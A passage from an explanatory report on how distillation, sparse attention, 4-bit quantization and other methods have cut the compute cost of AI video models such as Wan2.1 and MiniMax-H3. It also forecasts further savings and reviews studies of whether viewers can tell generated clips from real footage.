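3. Two networks each predict the clean clip from the noisy one. One is the unchanged teacher. The other is a critic that trains continually on the student's own clips.
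4. The difference between the two predictions shows how the teacher's clips differ from the student's, and the program adjusts the student in that direction.

The teacher uses guidance in the third step, so the student learns to produce the guided result in a single pass. That removes the second pass at every step and accounts for the first factor of two in the table.

Distribution matching has a known weakness, which follows from the quantity it minimizes:

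mismatch = average over the student's clips of log(p_student ÷ p_teacher)

Here p_student and p_teacher are the probabilities that each model would make a given clip. If the student makes a clip that the teacher almost never would, p_teacher is tiny and the penalty is large. But clips that the student never makes don't enter the average, so it can score well by making only a narrow range of clips that the teacher is likely to make.

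*SparkDiffusion* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of variety. Each model made five clips from each of 1,000 prompts, and a separate video-recognition network scored how much the five differed. By that measure, clips from two earlier fast versions of Wan2.1, FastWan and TurboDiffusion, varied about 40 percent less than the original model's, and clips from the SparkDiffusion model varied 30 percent less. Lower variety could raise the cost of a usable clip, since a second attempt at the same prompt is more likely to repeat the first one's faults.

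SparkDiffusion keeps more variety by using consistency training for its first step and distribution matching for its last two. Liu and colleagues reasoned that the noisiest steps settle the overall layout and motion, while later ones add detail. They tested this on a version of Wan2.1 whose attention they had cut so far that its clips came out damaged. Using the original model's predictions in the five noisiest of 50 steps removed most of the damage, while doing the same in the five least noisy steps made almost no difference. The combined training scored 83.2 on VBench, above distribution matching alone (82.6) and consistency training alone (81.9) but below the original model (83.7).

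### Cheaper passes

Sparse attention uses a quick estimate to find which comparisons matter and skips the rest. JetDiffusion's 77-frame clip has 76,800 pieces, so full attention makes 5.9 billion comparisons in each layer. JetDiffusion first groups neighbouring pieces into 300 blocks of 256 and averages the pieces in each block. It compares the averages with one another, which takes only 90,000 comparisons, and picks the 30 best matches for each block. It then compares individual pieces only between matched blocks, which takes about 590 million comparisons, a tenth of the original number. Finally, it adds a rough summary of the whole clip, calculated from the block averages, so that every piece still receives some information from the rest of the clip.

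Skipping 90 percent of the comparisons makes attention about six times faster rather than ten, because choosing blocks and rearranging data also take time. Also using 4-bit numbers raises the speedup to about 30-fold on the RTX 5090 and 8-fold on the GB300. On the GB300, preparing the data takes as long as the detailed comparisons.

Faster attention helps only as far as attention was the bottleneck. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the effect on the whole job as:

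speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − α) + α ÷ r + ω)

Here α is the share of the original time spent on attention, r is how many times faster attention becomes, and ω is any extra work elsewhere. After JetDiffusion cuts Wan2.1 to three passes on the RTX 5090, attention takes about 67 of the remaining 100 seconds. Making attention 28.5 times faster, with no extra work, gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.33 + 0.67 ÷ 28.5) = 2.8 times, close to the 2.9 in the table. If attention took no time at all, the speedup would be 3.0 times.

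Skipping still more comparisons saves less additional time and is more likely to damage the clips. When Liu and colleagues raised the share skipped from 90 to 97 percent, the time on an RTX 5090 fell by about a quarter, from 23.7 to 18.0 seconds. With ordinary training, the clips had broken structure, mosaic-like textures and flicker, even though the training error kept falling. Ordinary training checks one denoising step at a time, so it misses small errors that build up over the whole process. Adding step distillation repaired most of the damage, because it trains the model on the results of its steps.

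Quantization speeds up the other layers too. Wan2.1 normally uses 16 bits for each number, while JetDiffusion uses a 4-bit format called NVFP4, which has only 16 codes. The program divides the numbers into small groups, scales each group so that its largest number fits, and rounds every number to the nearest value the format allows. The chip multiplies these 4-bit numbers and then corrects for the scales. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have circuits for 4-bit multiplication, but those in the older H100 go no lower than 8 bits.

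One very large number in a group can make the rest less precise, because the scale that fits it leaves too few distinct values for the smaller numbers. SVDQuant, another method in the survey, corrects much of this error with a small additional calculation at 16 bits. JetDiffusion leaves out such corrections to save time and retrains the network instead. Each 4-bit layer receives the same input as its 16-bit original, and the program adjusts the 4-bit layer until the outputs match as closely as possible. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 scored 82.7 on VBench with the full training recipe and 81.7 when training went straight to distribution matching.

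This retraining is small compared with training a model from scratch. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the 4-bit stage took 500 updates with 16 examples each, and the distribution-matching stage took 200. The recipe also needs only written prompts, so people without a large video library can use it on any open model.

Quantization can save much more memory than time. At 4 bits, the weights of the larger Wan2.1 take about 7 GB instead of 28. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running AI models, tested 8-bit weights on MiniMax-H3, a newer open model that generates video with sound. Peak memory fell by 39 percent, but time by only 5 percent.

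### Smaller latents and lighter decoders

Compressing the latent further reduces the number of pieces before any other method is applied. If each piece covered 32 × 32 pixels instead of Wan's 16 × 16, a clip would have a quarter as many pieces and need a sixteenth as many comparisons.

MiniMax-H3 appears to have made a similar saving. The vLLM project counts 58,758 pieces, including text and sound, in a standard test clip at 1344 × 768 pixels. The timings suggest that this is the project's ten-second, 243-frame clip, which Wan's compression would turn into about 250,000 pieces. But with fewer pieces, each one has to describe more of the picture, and the decoder has to invent whatever the latent leaves out. Developers also have to train the main network on the new kind of latent, which is a much larger job than distillation. JetDiffusion keeps Wan's latent, so none of its gain comes from this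 method.

A model can also start at a lower resolution and enlarge the latent partway through. LTX-2.5, one of the models that *Spark-H3* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests, makes 4K video this way. It takes eight steps at 1920 × 1088 pixels, then three more at 3840 × 2176. The steps that settle the layout therefore process only a quarter as many pieces as the final steps.

The decoder's speed matters only once the other steps are fast. In the unmodified Wan2.1, reading the prompt and decoding the video take 4.9 of the 3,177 total seconds on an RTX 5090. After JetDiffusion sped up the passes, these two steps took almost a third of the total time. Switching to a tiny decoder called TAEHV cut their combined time to 0.9 seconds and lowered the VBench score by 0.2 points.

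Developers who measure only the denoising can report very large gains. *USV* (Wu, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) made denoising 83 times faster in the small version of Wan2.1, but the whole job only 22.7 times faster. If the other work took as long as before, its share of the total time rose from about 3 percent to almost three-quarters.

### Images, laptops and phones

Image generation has also dropped from 20–50 steps to 1–4. FLUX.1-schnell needs four, and researchers first used distribution matching to train a one-step image generator. Going from 50 steps with guidance to one step cuts the number of passes from 100 to one.

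Sparse attention helps much less with images. For a single frame, removing attention entirely would save only about a fifth of the computation in the small version of Wan2.1 and, going by the timings above, about a tenth in the large one. On very short inputs, sparse attention can even be slower than ordinary attention. Wu and colleagues found that theirs took more than twice as long with 960 pieces, because choosing the blocks took more time than skipping comparisons saved. Image developers therefore gain more from fewer steps, shorter numbers, smaller latents and smaller networks.

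Together these methods let laptops and phones generate images and short videos. Nvidia's Sana, an image model from 2024, compresses height and width by a factor of 32 rather than 8, and its smallest version makes a 1024 × 1024 image in under a second on a laptop graphics chip with 16 GB of memory. Snap's SnapFusion, from 2023, could make a 512 × 512 image on an iPhone in under two seconds, using eight steps. Snap's later SnapGen-V, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, made a five-second video on a phone in about five seconds.

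The larger video models still need a powerful graphics card. abhishekchohan's *minimax h3 fp8* describes a volunteer's 8-bit version of MiniMax-H3 that can run on a 32 GB consumer card at 544 × 960 pixels. It keeps most of the model in the computer's main memory and loads one block at a time, which reduces peak memory use on the card to 16.4 GB. ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026) reports that in August the makers of FastH3, a much faster version, still listed support for gaming cards and Apple computers as future work.

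### What a clip costs to compute

At $10 per GPU-hour, close to what a GB300 cost to rent in late 2026, the 4.8-second clip from Wan2.1 costs:

before: 489 ÷ 3,600 × $10 = $1.36

after: 4.11 ÷ 3,600 × $10 = $0.011

Each second of video therefore costs about a quarter of a cent, down from 28 cents. If only one clip in four is good enough to keep, a usable second costs about 1 cent. Google's lowest list price for silent 720p video is 3 cents a second before counting any rejected clips.

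If the rent doubled to $20 an hour, the JetDiffusion clip would cost 2.3 cents, still about one-sixtieth of what the unmodified model's clip cost at the old rent. The rent would have to reach about $1,190 an hour to cancel the whole saving.

The saving is larger still on a home RTX 5090. At about $0.71 an hour for the card and electricity, the cost of the clip falls from roughly 63 cents to 0.23 cents. Someone who already owns the card pays only for electricity, about 0.05 cents per clip.

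### How far to trust the speed-ups

JetDiffusion can be checked against two similar systems. *TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined step distillation, sparse attention and 8-bit numbers in December 2025. SparkDiffusion followed in September 2026. The table gives only the time for the network passes, because neither team counted the time spent reading the prompt or decoding the video. All three systems use three steps.

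| System | Chip | Comparisons skipped | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboDiffusion | RTX 5090 | 90% | 4,767 s | 24 s | 199× |
| SparkDiffusion | RTX 5090 | 97% | 4,769 s | 18 s | 265× |
| SparkDiffusion | H100 | 97% | 1,757 s | 8.0 s | 220× |
| JetDiffusion | RTX 5090 | 90% | 3,172 s | 10.8 s | 295× |
| JetDiffusion | GB300 | 90% | 488 s | 3.8 s | 127× |

The starting times on the RTX 5090 differ by half, even though the jobs are nearly the same size: 81 frames of 720 × 1280 pixels make 75,600 pieces, and JetDiffusion's 77 slightly taller frames make 76,800. If JetDiffusion had started from 4,769 seconds, it could have reported a gain of more than 440-fold. The finishing times are a better guide to progress, and they fell from 24 seconds to 10.8 in eleven months, a factor of 2.2. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran TurboDiffusion themselves with three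 steps and the same light decoder. The whole job took 27.3 seconds, compared with 11.6 for JetDiffusion.

The RTX 5090 baseline times also exaggerate the new systems' speedups, because they were measured with FlashAttention-2, an older program for computing attention. Switching to SageAttention2++, which uses numbers with fewer bits and needs no retraining, cuts each pass from 32.6 seconds to 17.7. Anyone already using it would gain only about half as much from JetDiffusion.

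The GB300 comparison is more reliable, because the researchers measured both times and used a recent attention program for the unmodified model. Its 119-fold gain for the whole job is therefore the best single figure. That figure applies only if users would otherwise run all 50 steps. If they would have accepted 20, the gain would be about 48-fold.

Not all of the savings depend on new chips. JetDiffusion's 4-bit arithmetic needs a Blackwell chip, but cutting 100 passes to 3 works on any chip. SparkDiffusion uses 8-bit numbers and achieved a 220-fold saving on an H100, a chip from 2022. At the late-November rent of $2.95 an hour, eight seconds on an H100 cost 0.66 cents. A few more seconds for decoding would bring the total to about a cent, roughly what JetDiffusion costs on a GB300.

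The effect on quality is harder to establish. TurboDiffusion's developers offered only side-by-side clips as evidence, while the other two teams relied mainly on the VBench benchmark. JetDiffusion scored 84.1 on VBench, compared with 81.8 for the unmodified Wan2.1, the model it imitates. When Wu and colleagues gave both models longer, more detailed prompts, JetDiffusion scored 84.6 and the original scored 84.8. In a like-for-like test, the longer prompts alone raised the original's score by 2.2 points, about as much as JetDiffusion's reported lead.

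SparkDiffusion at 97 percent sparsity lowered the physics score on VBench-2.0, a tougher benchmark, from 62.8 to 58.6 and the common-sense score from 64.0 to 59.0. TurboDiffusion lowered them about as much. Errors of these kinds, such as an object moving in an impossible way, might reveal that a clip is synthetic.

Wu and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of clips. Counting ties as half a vote, JetDiffusion won 49 percent of its comparisons with the unmodified model and 67.5 percent of those with TurboDiffusion. These results are better evidence than the VBench scores that the hundredfold saving came with little loss of overall appeal, although participants chose the clip they preferred, not the one they thought was real.

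### Smaller gains on a newer model

All three systems speed up a model from early 2025, and speeding up an old model matters less if viewers now expect more. MiniMax-H3, from 2026, is a harder test because it makes longer clips at 24 frames a second with sound, and its text encoder alone takes about 51.5 GB of memory at 16 bits.

Tang and colleagues made MiniMax-H3 more than twice as fast by adding sparse attention alone, without retraining, in a system they call Spark-H3. When the system computed a tenth of the blocks in full, the passes for a 14.4-second clip took 1,630 seconds instead of 4,062, which is 2.5 times as fast. Computing a fifth of the blocks in full was 2.3 times as fast and kept the result closer to the original clip.

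Spark-H3 first sorts the pieces so that those with similar matches are grouped together. At one-tenth density, the chosen blocks then carried 80 percent of the total attention weight, compared with 61 percent when blocks followed position in the clip. The speedup is modest partly because the first 4 of the 20 steps keep full attention to protect the layout. Those four steps take about 812 seconds, half the new total, while each of the other 16 runs about four times as fast as before. With a version of the model distilled to eight steps, Spark-H3 cut the time to 717 seconds, 5.7 times faster than the starting point.

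More efficient software can speed up generation while doing the same calculations. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 1.95-fold on eight H200 chips from this alone. Adding sparse attention and caching, which reuses results from one denoising step in the next, raised the speedup to 6.2-fold. But the clips then differed noticeably from the originals, with similarity scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical.

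Retraining a model saves more computing. FastH3, from the open-source project FastVideo, runs 4 passes instead of 49 and skips 90 percent of the attention comparisons. According to ComfyUI Wiki, it makes a 15-second clip with sound in 47.2 seconds on one B200 GPU, 14.4 times faster than the original model. Running fewer passes accounts for a factor of 12 in that speedup.

The gain is much smaller than Wan2.1's because MiniMax-H3 was already more efficient. It runs one pass per step, so there is no second pass to remove, and its smaller latent leaves less attention to skip. Before any speed-up, MiniMax-H3 needed about 45 GPU-seconds per second of video, while Wan2.1 needed 102 on a GB300. The sped-up versions need 3.1 for FastH3, based on MiniMax-H3, and 0.9 for JetDiffusion, based on Wan2.1. At $10 per GPU-hour, FastH3's clip costs 13 cents, or 0.9 cents per second of video, nearly four times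 as much per second as JetDiffusion's silent video.

Using more chips shortens the wait but raises the cost. Eight B200s finish the same FastH3 clip in 15.5 seconds but use 124 processor-seconds, 2.6 times as many as one chip. *Video DeltaNet*, which adds a form of attention that needs less computing to MiniMax-H3, makes a 14.4-second clip on eight B200s in 11.2 seconds, less time than the clip takes to play. This costs about 25 cents at the same rental rate.

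These faster versions appeared quickly. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA v1.0* (2026) dates the first preview version to 7 August and improved four- and eight-step versions to 11 August, and FastH3 followed later that month. Their quality is less certain than their speed. FastH3 can be worse than the original model at difficult motion, fine detail and sound, and vLLM, which measured FastH3's speed on eight B300s, does not claim that it matches the original's quality.

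## How much more computing can be saved

Developers cannot repeat most of the savings that made Wan2.1 about a hundred times cheaper to run. JetDiffusion gained a factor of 33 by cutting the number of passes from 100 to 3, and cutting it from 3 to 1 can add at most a factor of 3. Larger savings would have to come from models that need less computation to begin with.

### What is left to cut in JetDiffusion

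JetDiffusion takes 11.64 seconds to make a 4.8-second clip on an RTX 5090. The three network passes take 10.76 seconds of that, and everything else, mainly reading the prompt and decoding the video, takes 0.88 seconds. Wu and colleagues timed one attention call at 19.7 milliseconds. The larger Wan2.1 has 40 layers, each with one such call per pass, so attention takes about 2.4 seconds of the three passes and the rest of the computation takes about 8.4. The table uses these times to estimate how much each further cut would save.

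| Change | Time for the clip | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| JetDiffusion as it is | 11.6 s | |
| Skip 97% of comparisons instead of 90% | 10.3 s | 1.1× |
| Attention takes no time | 9.3 s | 1.3× |
| Two passes instead of three | 8.1 s | 1.4× |
| Other layers twice as fast | 7.4 s | 1.6× |
| One pass | 4.5 s | 2.6× |
| One pass, free attention, other layers twice as fast | 2.3 s | 5.1× |
| All passes take no time | 0.88 s | 13× |

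The 13-fold limit is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes. A commute of 50 minutes by train and 10 minutes on foot will always take at least 10 minutes, however fast the train goes. JetDiffusion's passes take 10.76 ÷ 11.64 = 0.924 of the total time, so speeding them up can make the whole job at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.924), or about 13, times faster. On a GB300 the same calculation gives about 15. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the gain from faster attention applies the same law.

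The limit holds only while the other work takes 0.88 seconds, and that time can be reduced too. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time needed to decode four frames of 480p video from 147 milliseconds to 1. Wan's original decoder repeatedly enlarges the picture and processes it at every size. The replacement has almost as many parameters but does nearly all its work on the small latent grid, then turns each position into a patch of pixels in one final step. The original decoder still scored better on some automatic measures of visual quality, and a separate replacement has to be trained for each model.

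If a similar change cut JetDiffusion's other work to a tenth, the limit would rise from 13 to more than 100. But generating the clip would still take 10.8 seconds, down from 11.6, so nearly all the savings still have to come from the passes.

### What further cuts do to quality

Models can already generate images in a single denoising step, but this works less well for video. Chou and colleagues found that cutting Causal Forcing++, a fast version of the small Wan2.1 model, from two steps to one significantly degraded the picture. It also saved only 15 percent of the time, because most of the work in that system happened outside the denoising steps.

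Developers may not have to choose between one full pass and two. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a method called TMD, in which a small extra network refines the clip several times using the results of one pass through the main network. Each refinement takes much less computing than another full pass.

Models with few steps also tend to make less varied clips, and restoring the variety can lower other scores. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) tests a way to adjust a four-step version of Wan2.1 without changing its main network. The adjustment raised one measure of variety by 27 percent, but the picture-quality score fell from 0.698 to 0.675 and the score for amount of motion fell from 0.531 to 0.329. The original 50-step model scored 0.371 for motion, so the drop in motion may not be a fault.

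Other methods retrain the model. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) reports more variety in content and camera position than two earlier methods achieved. But when *A First-Step Bias* tested the released model, one variety score was higher than with ordinary distillation and another was no better. *Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation* (2026) has a stronger result. On the small Wan2.1, its method ranked first in quality, overall score and variety among the methods compared. This shows that variety can survive with the four or eight passes its models use, but not whether it can survive with one.

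It is also uncertain how much computing even fewer bits would save. Going from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers could at best double the speed of the arithmetic, and only on chips with circuits for 2-bit arithmetic. BitsFusion, a 2024 method, stores an image model's weights in about 2 bits each, which saves memory but doesn't by itself make the multiplication faster. Even 4-bit numbers are not always faster than 8-bit ones. On the GB300, Wu and colleagues left one of the two multiplications in attention at 8 bits because packing the 4-bit numbers took too long.

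Skipping more comparisons now brings only small gains in speed. When Wu and colleagues cut the share of comparisons that JetDiffusion computes from 30 percent to 10 percent, each pass became only 1.3 times faster. The VBench score barely changed, falling from 84.2 to 84.0.

Quality becomes a problem when a model skips somewhere above 90 percent of comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that versions of Wan2.1 skipping 80 or 90 percent stayed close to the original, but versions skipping 95 or 97 percent did not. Training the sparse models 40 times longer than usual did not fix this. Even after step distillation, their finished model still scored lower on physics and common sense.

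### Models that need less work

A smaller model needs less arithmetic in every layer. Chou and colleagues built fast versions of Wan2.1 in two sizes. The version with 1.3 billion parameters took 36 milliseconds to make four frames on a B200 GPU, and the version with 14 billion took 158. The larger one therefore cost 4.4 times as much to run, yet their VBench scores were almost the same, at 84.2 for the smaller and 84.4 for the larger. But the larger model produced more legible text and more realistic lighting and shadows, which matter for realism but hardly affect the VBench score.

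Designing a model to be small can also save computing. *SANA-Video* describes an Nvidia model that runs 16 times faster than similarly small models such as the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. With 4-bit numbers, it makes a five-second 720p clip on an RTX 5090 in 29 seconds. JetDiffusion uses a much larger model but makes a slightly shorter clip in 11.6 seconds, presumably because it runs so few passes. Developers could combine the separate savings from running few passes and using a small, efficient network.

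Compressing the latent more heavily also saves computation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, cites LTX-Video as a model that compresses enough to keep full attention practical. In tests by Chou and colleagues at about 480p, LTX-Video's successor, LTX-2.5, made a clip in 11 seconds on a B200, while Wan2.2 took 118 seconds. LTX-2.5 scored 83.6 on VBench and Wan2.2 84.7. Compression explains only part of the tenfold difference in time, since the models also differ in clip length and number of steps.

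LTX-2.5's method of starting at low resolution also works with two different models. ComfyUI Wiki's *NVIDIA H3 Super Acceleration* (2026) describes an Nvidia system in which MiniMax-H3 makes a draft at 896 × 512 pixels in four steps and an LTX model refines it at 1344 × 768 in three. The system makes a five-second clip in 6.85 seconds on one GB200, 22 times faster than the standard software. That is about 1.4 processor-seconds per second of video, less than half what FastH3 needs, although FastH3's figure is for a longer clip. The LTX model generates the fine detail, so the result may differ from what MiniMax-H3 would have made alone.

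### Attention that grows in proportion to length

Linear attention avoids the steep growth in computation as clips get longer. It keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of pieces. Each frame updates the summary and each piece reads from it, so doubling the clip's length only doubles the computation. But a fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a long clip.

*Video DeltaNet* therefore combines the two kinds in a version of MiniMax-H3. Each frame uses ordinary attention for nearby frames and for the first and last frames, and gets information about the rest of the clip from the running summary. On a B200, this made each pass 1.6 times faster for a clip of about 6 seconds and 2.6 times faster for one of about 14. Reducing the number of passes from 50 to 8 then cut the denoising time for the longer clip from 308 seconds to 49.

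In the developers' tests at 50 passes, the modified model scored slightly below the original on some quality measures, such as whether the scene stayed coherent, and above it on others. Removing the running summary and keeping only nearby frames lowered six of eight quality scores, which suggests the summary carries useful information.

Ghafoorian and Habibian report in *ReHyAt* that converting an existing model to their hybrid takes only about 160 GPU-hours of training, or $1,600 at $10 an hour. Developers still seem reluctant to drop ordinary attention completely. *SANA-Video 2.0* (2026) uses one layer of it for every three linear layers and reports quality equal to that of models with full attention. This design cuts the number of comparisons in ordinary attention by a factor of four, but that number still grows with the square of the clip's length.

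These methods help most with large clips. *WaveAlign* (2026) found that attention took 73 percent of generation time for a video of 76,000 pieces and 90 percent for one of 364,000. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from faster attention to 3.7 times for the smaller video and 10 times for the larger one. The cost of long, high-resolution video can therefore fall further than that of the five-second clips used in most tests.

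### Generating video as it plays

Streaming generators make a few frames at a time and reuse stored results from earlier frames instead of processing the whole clip again. They usually use only a limited stretch of earlier video, so each new second takes about as much computing as the last, however long the video runs.

The small FastFrames model responds in 36 milliseconds on one B200, 7.6 times faster than Causal Forcing++, with a similar VBench score. More than half of the old system's time went to decoding and to an extra network pass that cleaned up the stored results. Chou and colleagues replaced that pass with a small network that takes about 2 milliseconds. They also reorganized the code so that each remaining pass takes 16 milliseconds instead of 42.

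*Wave Forcing* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 135 frames a second by spreading the work over eight H200 chips, while a comparable system on one chip reached 19. Each of the eight chips therefore produced about 12 percent fewer frames than the single chip, so the video was generated seven times faster but cost slightly more.

The table compares systems by processor time, assuming 16 frames a second for those based on Wan2.1. The MiniMax-H3 systems make 24 frames a second. Video DeltaNet's figure covers only the passes.

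| System | Chip | Frame size | Processor-seconds per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetDiffusion, 14 billion parameters | GB300 | 1280 × 768 | 0.86 |
| Draft and refinement, MiniMax-H3 | GB200 | 1344 × 768 | 1.4 |
| Video DeltaNet, 8 passes, MiniMax-H3 | B200 | 1344 × 768 | 3.4 |
| FastFrames, 14 billion parameters | B200 | 832 × 480 | 0.63 |
| FastFrames, 1.3 billion parameters | B200 | 832 × 480 | 0.14 |
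| Wave Forcing, 1.3 billion parameters | 8 × H200 | 832 × 480 | 0.95 |

Streaming has not yet reduced the processor time large models need for the same picture size. The 14-billion-parameter FastFrames model uses about three-quarters of JetDiffusion's processor time but makes only two-fifths as many pixels. FastFrames could still improve, because Chou and colleagues left out methods such as sparse attention.

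*Ultra Flash* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes existing streaming models as limited to low resolutions such as 480p, and proposes a multi-stage system to reach higher ones. *ReGenVC* (2026) argues more broadly that real-time systems lose fidelity by using heavy compression, sparsity and low-precision numbers, although it is promoting an alternative that relies on more chips.

Long streams can also have faults that ordinary scores don't reflect. When Jin and colleagues generated 100-second videos, Causal Forcing had the highest overall quality score among the models tested, but its camera drifted until the subject left the picture. One sample that should have shown a person reading ended up showing pillows and a headboard. Rolling Forcing kept its subjects in view but had much less motion. The five-step version of Wave Forcing largely avoided both problems and had a motion score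 of 91, compared with 37 for Rolling Forcing.

Chou and colleagues also let people steer a camera through scenes generated by the original and accelerated versions of another small model. Of 74 responses, 54 percent rated the two equally photorealistic, 27 percent chose the original and 19 percent chose the faster version. The faster version therefore lost little realism compared with the original, but people didn't compare either one with real footage.

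### Whether AI systems will find more savings

AI systems can already write some kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's operations on a chip. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a kernel for a language-model operation without any hand-written code for the chip. It ran 1.71 times faster than the standard version on a B200, compared with 1.68 times for the best entry in a contest category where people worked with AI.

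*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports larger speedups, of 2.8 to 3.4 times over an automatic compiler, on three small operations. For two of the three, the paper's figures imply that the compiler's code was slower than ordinary uncompiled code, so it was easy to beat. Small operations also take up little of a video model's running time, so speeding them up can save only a little of the total (Amdahl's law).

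Better code speeds up large models less because more of their running time goes to arithmetic that the chip already does efficiently. The coding improvements in FastFrames made each pass 2.5 times faster for the small model but only 1.2 times faster for the large one.

AI agents can also choose and combine known methods. *Sol Video Inference Engine* (2026) describes agents that tune caching, sparse attention, low-precision numbers and kernels for a particular model and chip, making three video models roughly two to three times faster. *Sol-LTX-Infer demo videos (B300 / sm_103, CUDA 13)* gives timings for two of them. LTX-2.3 went from 99 seconds to 41, and Cosmos3-Super from 345 to 130. Most of these savings overlap with those in JetDiffusion, so adding them would not make it another two to three times faster. The agents mainly help by bringing known savings to each new model sooner.

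The search is affordable for a large service. The full evaluation of *KernelOPT* (2026), another system of this kind, used about 1,100 hours on H200 chips and 115 million tokens. At the late-November rate of $6.88 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $7,600. A company spending $1 million a month on video generation would recover that rental cost within a month if its costs fell by 1 percent. The paper warns that the system's checks don't prove that a new kernel gives the same results as the old one, so errors could still affect the video.

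All these systems improve methods that people had already invented. An AI system that invented a much better kind of video model could save far more computing, but none of these tests measured that ability.

### A range for further savings

A short 720p clip of JetDiffusion's quality will probably need 3 to 30 times less computing by about 2031, with 10 times as the central estimate. The saving might be about threefold by the end of 2028. These figures exclude gains from faster chips, including any built specially for video.

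The low end of the range requires only modest progress. Going from three passes to two and making the other layers twice as fast would cut JetDiffusion's time from 11.6 seconds to 5.3, a factor of 2.2. Better code and a slightly smaller model could provide the rest of the savings.

The high end requires several difficult improvements at once. Suppose one pass were enough, attention took almost no time, the other layers ran twice as fast, a model a quarter of the size matched today's quality, and the work outside the passes fell to a tenth. The clip would then take about 0.44 seconds, which is 26 times faster. In tests so far, single-pass video and smaller models have both produced visibly worse results, so this outcome depends on better training as well as faster software.

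A tenfold saving over five years is about 1.6-fold a year. That is slower than the 2.2-fold improvement between TurboDiffusion and JetDiffusion in eleven months, but those systems still had easier savings available. The 1.6-fold rate is close to the 1.7-fold yearly fall in the cost of using language models to answer the easiest band of science questions.

The low end of this range is fairly firm, but the high end is a judgement, and a major discovery, perhaps by AI, could push savings beyond it. The range also assumes that quality stays the same, which most of the studies test only with VBench or general preference ratings. The best image models already need only one pass, so there is probably less computing left to save on images than on long, high-resolution video.

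## Whether cheap output passes as real

At least one fast open model now makes clips that viewers cannot tell from real footage, but only in an easy setting, where the model continues a real frame into five silent seconds of one person talking. In a test with harder scenes, such as disasters and crowds, viewers still spotted about two-thirds of the clips from open models.

The 50 percent standard of realism assumes that half of what viewers see is real. This formula puts studies with a different mix on the same scale:

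average accuracy = (share of fakes called fake + share of real clips called real) ÷ 2

The share of fakes caught can mislead on its own. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) report in *DF26*, a set of test videos of people speaking, that viewers spotted 52.6 percent of the fakes, and describe this as near chance. But the same viewers mistook only 24 percent of the real clips for fakes, and if they couldn't tell the difference, they would have called the fakes fake at that same rate. Their average accuracy on real and fake clips was 64.3 percent, while someone who called every clip real would average 50 percent.

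### Tests of the leading video models

One of the lowest scores comes from *The Turing Reel*, Runway's test of its own Gen-4.5 model, published in January 2026. In it, 1,043 people each judged ten real clips and ten generated ones, all five seconds long. Runway gave the model the first frame of each piece of stock footage and kept its first attempt at continuing it. Viewers were right 57.1 percent of the time. They did best on faces, hands and human movement (58 to 65 percent) and slightly worse than guessing on animals and architecture (45 to 47 percent).

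Runway claims that over 90 percent of participants could not reliably tell generated video from real video. That figure depends on the company's threshold for reliability, which was 15 correct answers out of 20. A person who judges 70 percent of clips correctly on average would miss that threshold 58 percent of the time. If everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have reached it by luck, but 99 did, so some viewers could tell. Runway also chose the footage and had an interest in the result.

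A university study, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat higher accuracy with other models. In November 2025, the researchers showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The viewers were right 62.5 percent of the time and showed no overall bias towards answering "real" or "AI". The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism, so randomly chosen ones would probably have been easier to spot.

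Two eye-tracking studies of Google's Veo 3.1 suggest that how well people judge whether a video is real depends on its subject and on whether they watch it twice. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed 40 people each five-second clip once. They were right 70.8 percent of the time on physics demonstrations, such as a match going into a glass of water, and 62 percent on stock-style footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a group of 40 watched physics clips twice and were right 78.4 percent of the time. In one clip, juice pours from a dispenser but the liquid level never changes. People followed the stream on the first viewing and looked more at the level on the second. The studies used different groups and scenes, so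 the second viewing may not explain the whole gain.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, half of them real and the rest faked in one of three ways. Viewers spotted 43 percent of the fakes that Veo 3 made from text, 79 percent of those that the open model LTX Video made from a still image, and 49 percent of those in which Wan VACE, another open model, extended real footage beyond the edges of its frame. They recognized 64 percent of the real clips as real, so average accuracy across real and fake clips was about 54 percent for Veo, 72 percent for LTX Video and 57 percent for Wan VACE.

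Those figures don't show that text is a better starting point than an image, because each method used a different model. Each method also had only six clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts. The low score for Wan VACE, an open model, still matters for cost. A real video supplied the middle of every frame, so the model had to generate only the surroundings, and it did so convincingly.

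### Still images

Convincing still faces have been cheap to generate for years. Participants in a University of Florida study of deepfake faces did no better than chance on pictures, though they judged about two-thirds of videos correctly (University of Florida, 2026). About 2,200 people rated 200 faces, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, a 2019 adversarial network that makes each picture in one pass, so fake still faces could pass as real before the expensive models existed.

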